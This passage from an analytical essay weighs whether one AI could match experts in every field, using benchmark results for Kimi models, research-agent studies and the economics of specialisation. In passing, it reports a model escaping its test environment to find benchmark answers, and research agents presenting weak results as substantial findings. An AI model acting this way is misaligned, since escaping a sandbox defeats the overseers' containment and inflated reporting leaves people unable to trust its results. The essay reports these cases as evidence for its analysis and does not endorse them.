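The model without the material kept 83 per cent of the improvement over K3, which at face value suggests strong transfer from general programming. But the effect of removing the material looks larger when measured by the share of tasks the model failed, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

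All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test may have only 21 tasks. In that case, the removal lowered the score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. Even with 63 tasks, the loss would be within ordinary sampling error. The gain of ten tasks over K3 is much harder to attribute to chance, so the main question is what produced it.

K3 had already learned a good deal about hacking. According to Park, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base model as K3 without repeating the first and largest stage of training, and removed the cyberattack material only from later stages. K3.1 Pro therefore retained what the base model had learned about attacks. Irregular found that K3 was particularly effective at adapting published attack techniques. Later training in planning, debugging and using tools may have improved K3.1 Pro's ability to apply this knowledge without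 adding much to it.

K3's score may also have been unusually low for a model of its general ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a British and American government test of the same kind of skill. K3 scored 32.2 per cent on it, while top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain the gap. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose safety filters block advanced requests about attacks. If that is true, K3 could have learned Claude's general programming skills without the corresponding hacking skills. If so, part of K3.1 Pro's gain came from its hacking skills catching up to the level its programming ability could already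 support.

The other tests are another reason for caution. K3.1 Pro gained only about 5 points on long programming tasks, compared with 48 on hacking. Points on different tests are not equivalent, but general improvement in programming seems unlikely to explain the whole hacking gain. Some useful security material may have passed through the filter, since ordinary programming data contains many bug reports and security fixes. The model could also have found answers online, as K3 did on another benchmark in August after escaping its test environment, though there is no report of this happening here.

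Transfer probably explains part of the gain, but programming and hacking are closely related, so this is near transfer, like a locksmith learning to pick locks. To see how far a model can get without any knowledge of a subject, developers have to remove the material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering text related to biological weapons out of the entire training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did little better than guessing on questions about that subject, but did as well as models trained on unfiltered data on unrelated questions.

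The two cases are consistent if skills transfer between related fields but specific facts must be learned for each field. A developer who wants a model to cover every field can expect training in one field to help somewhat in related ones, but still has to supply the knowledge particular to each.

### Fields with checkable answers

People improve fastest when they find out quickly whether they were right, as chess players do. Reinforcement learning depends on this even more, because it needs a score for every attempt. If training on a task takes 1,000 scored attempts, a program that checks one per second can score them all in about 17 minutes, while one expert who needs two days for each would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years.

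People get uneven practice mostly because they choose a career or enjoy one subject more than others, whereas models get it largely because some answers are easier to check. Developers can give models enormous amounts of practice in mathematics and programming because answers there can often be checked automatically, but the choice of a research question can't be. Models' weaknesses should therefore cluster in fields where success is slow or hard to judge.

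*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Some of its evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In that study, AI agents (models that can carry out long tasks with tools) received the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

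The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers often made the right criticisms, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

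Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Both companies have since released stronger models. The study also covers only one point in time, so it can show a gap but not that the gap is growing. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the method with newer models, which would test whether it is.

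METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. In its earlier results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

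theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that developers can fill such gaps by paying people to record themselves doing a job and adding the recordings to the next training run. This could work for many jobs, and it would help with crafts that have little written material. But imitating recordings is a better way to match experts than to surpass them. To get beyond the people in the recordings, a model needs some way to tell which of its new ideas are good. A field without quick automatic checks is not closed to machines, because experts' ratings and historical outcomes can also provide feedback. These are usually slower, costlier or less reliable than running a program.

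The difference in feedback therefore makes an early all-round machine seem less likely, but it gives no reason to think that adding another field with good feedback would make a model worse at the others.

### Gains from trade

People also specialise because it leaves more time to use what they learn, even when they could learn more. Suppose two equally talented people each have 50,000 working hours, and law and medicine each take 10,000 hours to learn. If both learn both subjects, they have 60,000 hours between them left for clients and patients. If one learns law and the other medicine, they have 80,000. Learning a skill takes the same time however much it is used afterwards, so people get more from that time by learning few skills and using each one a lot. The economist Sherwin Rosen made this argument in 1983.

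Human careers therefore understate how broad people could be. They are even weaker evidence about machines, because the fixed cost of training a model is spread across all its copies. But every use adds to the cost of running a model, so using a large general model wastes money if a small specialised one can do the job as well.

Park gives K3.1 Pro's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a task with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 4 cents. If a specialised model could do the task equally well for a tenth of the price but cost $1 million to develop, it would pay for itself after about 28 million tasks. A delivery company might reach that number with customer messages, while a firm that handles a few thousand shipping disputes a year would do better with the general model.

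Breadth also adds less to a model's running costs than the model's size suggests. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4 per cent, for each token. The whole model still has to be in memory, so a large model needs expensive hardware, but storing knowledge of medicine adds little to the computation needed to answer a question about law.

Companies already divide work in this way. The delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune, though this divides work by difficulty more than by field. The programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build a specialised coding agent, so that specialist started from a general model. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a security model, Microsoft's answer to big security models.

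Running costs could therefore lead people to use mostly specialised models even after one model could do everything. Counting the models in use would then turn up mostly narrow machines, much as counting careers turns up mostly narrow people, but neither count would measure how broad a single person or machine could be.

### What counts as one system

A person has one body and one memory, so it is usually clear whose expertise is whose. With AI systems, which one scores higher can depend on whether we count tools such as web search as part of the system. Park reports that without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 outscored K3.1 Pro 59.8 to 51.1 on the full Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions written by experts. With tools, K3.1 Pro scored higher, 70.0 to 67.7.

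Krakauer suggests, based on a handful of recent models, that their growing use of tools for reasoning has also changed which benchmark scores correlate. A model can use a tool and still be competent at the task, like an accountant with a spreadsheet. But handing the whole task to another system doesn't make the model competent at it, just as forwarding every legal question to a lawyer doesn't make someone an expert in law.

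One reasonable test is whether the system can use knowledge from one field while working in another. Suppose a company asks whether a rival's drug infringes its patent, which takes both pharmacology and patent law to answer. If a simple router sends the question to a legal model, the answer will miss the pharmacology, so the system's legal and medical models are better described as two separate specialists. If the models exchange findings until they have solved the problem, they are closer to a team. A single model that uses both subjects in one line of reasoning passes the test.

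Models like K3 also pass, although they consist of many sub-networks that engineers call "experts". The name is misleading because there is usually no "law expert" that could be cut out. These models select sub-networks afresh for every token, and the developers of Mixtral, an earlier model of this kind, found no obvious pattern by topic in which ones it used.

When a system runs as many agents at once, the inference depends on whether the agents differ. A hundred copies of one model all have the same training, while a hundred human specialists each know something the others don't. Dividing work among copies of a broad model saves time but does not create the breadth. A group of agents that use different specialised models may be as capable as one all-round system, but its success is not evidence that one model can hold all that expertise.

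This distinction may hardly matter to someone who wants to know whether AI will outperform human experts. It matters more for work that depends on connecting distant fields. Even then, the important thing is how well the parts exchange information, and we can test that without first deciding how many individuals they make up.

### Which differences matter most

Here are the six differences, ranked by how much they change what we can infer from human narrowness.

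| Rank | Difference | Effect on the case for an all-round machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can learn many fields in parallel | Strongly for |
| 2 | Models improve fastest where answers are checkable | Against, mainly in open-ended fields |
| 3 | Mixed training limits interference | Moderately for, with large models not yet tested directly |
| 4 | Developers can copy a trained model | Moderately for |
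| 5 | Copies share the cost of training, but each use costs money | Slightly for what is possible, unclear for what people will use |
| 6 | A system can have several parts | Mostly changes the description |

Learning time comes first because limited time is enough by itself to prevent even the most talented person from becoming an expert in every field. Without this limit, the main argument for inferring a limit on machines from human careers is much weaker. Feedback comes second because it is the most likely cause of lasting gaps in an otherwise broadly competent machine.

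Interference could rank first if learning each new field made a model worse at the earlier ones, whatever the model's size, because parallel learning would then no longer help much. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, but most of the controlled experiments used fairly small models and a few related subjects. Copying ranks below interference because a developer first needs an all-round model to copy. The last two differences affect which systems people build and how we count them more than what one system can do.

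### Human limits that may carry over

The best case for a shared limit concerns fields in which experts learn from slow results:

1. In some fields, written knowledge is not enough. Experts also need to see how their decisions turn out.
2. Some of these results take years to arrive. A surgeon may wait fifteen years to learn whether a new kind of artificial hip lasts.
3. Parallel training and copying do not shorten the wait. A thousand copies can follow a thousand patients, but the fifteen-year results still take fifteen years.
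4. Fields also change, so a model has to keep learning after its release. Learning in sequence brings back the risk of forgetting, unless the developer keeps training it on the older fields too.
5. So a machine would have some of the same difficulties as people in becoming and remaining an expert in such fields.

The fourth premise is that machines have their own version of the upkeep that limits human breadth. Suppose that when a model learns new material in one field, it must also revise every other field it covers, and that the revision in each is equal to 5 per cent of the new material. A model that covers 100 fields would then need about five times as much revision as new learning. A person with a fixed number of hours could not do this, but a developer might pay for it. Upkeep would therefore make breadth more expensive without setting a firm limit on the number of fields.

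The first three premises are harder to escape, though old records help. A hospital system may already have fifteen-year results for thousands of patients, far more than any surgeon sees in a career, and a model could learn from them at once. The difficulty is greatest when results come slowly and the situation is new, as with an untested type of implant or an unusual research programme. Human experts lack good feedback in those cases too, so a model might not need much of it to beat them. But to surpass experts in every field, one system would also have to surpass them in the few fields where people have learned something that nobody has recorded.
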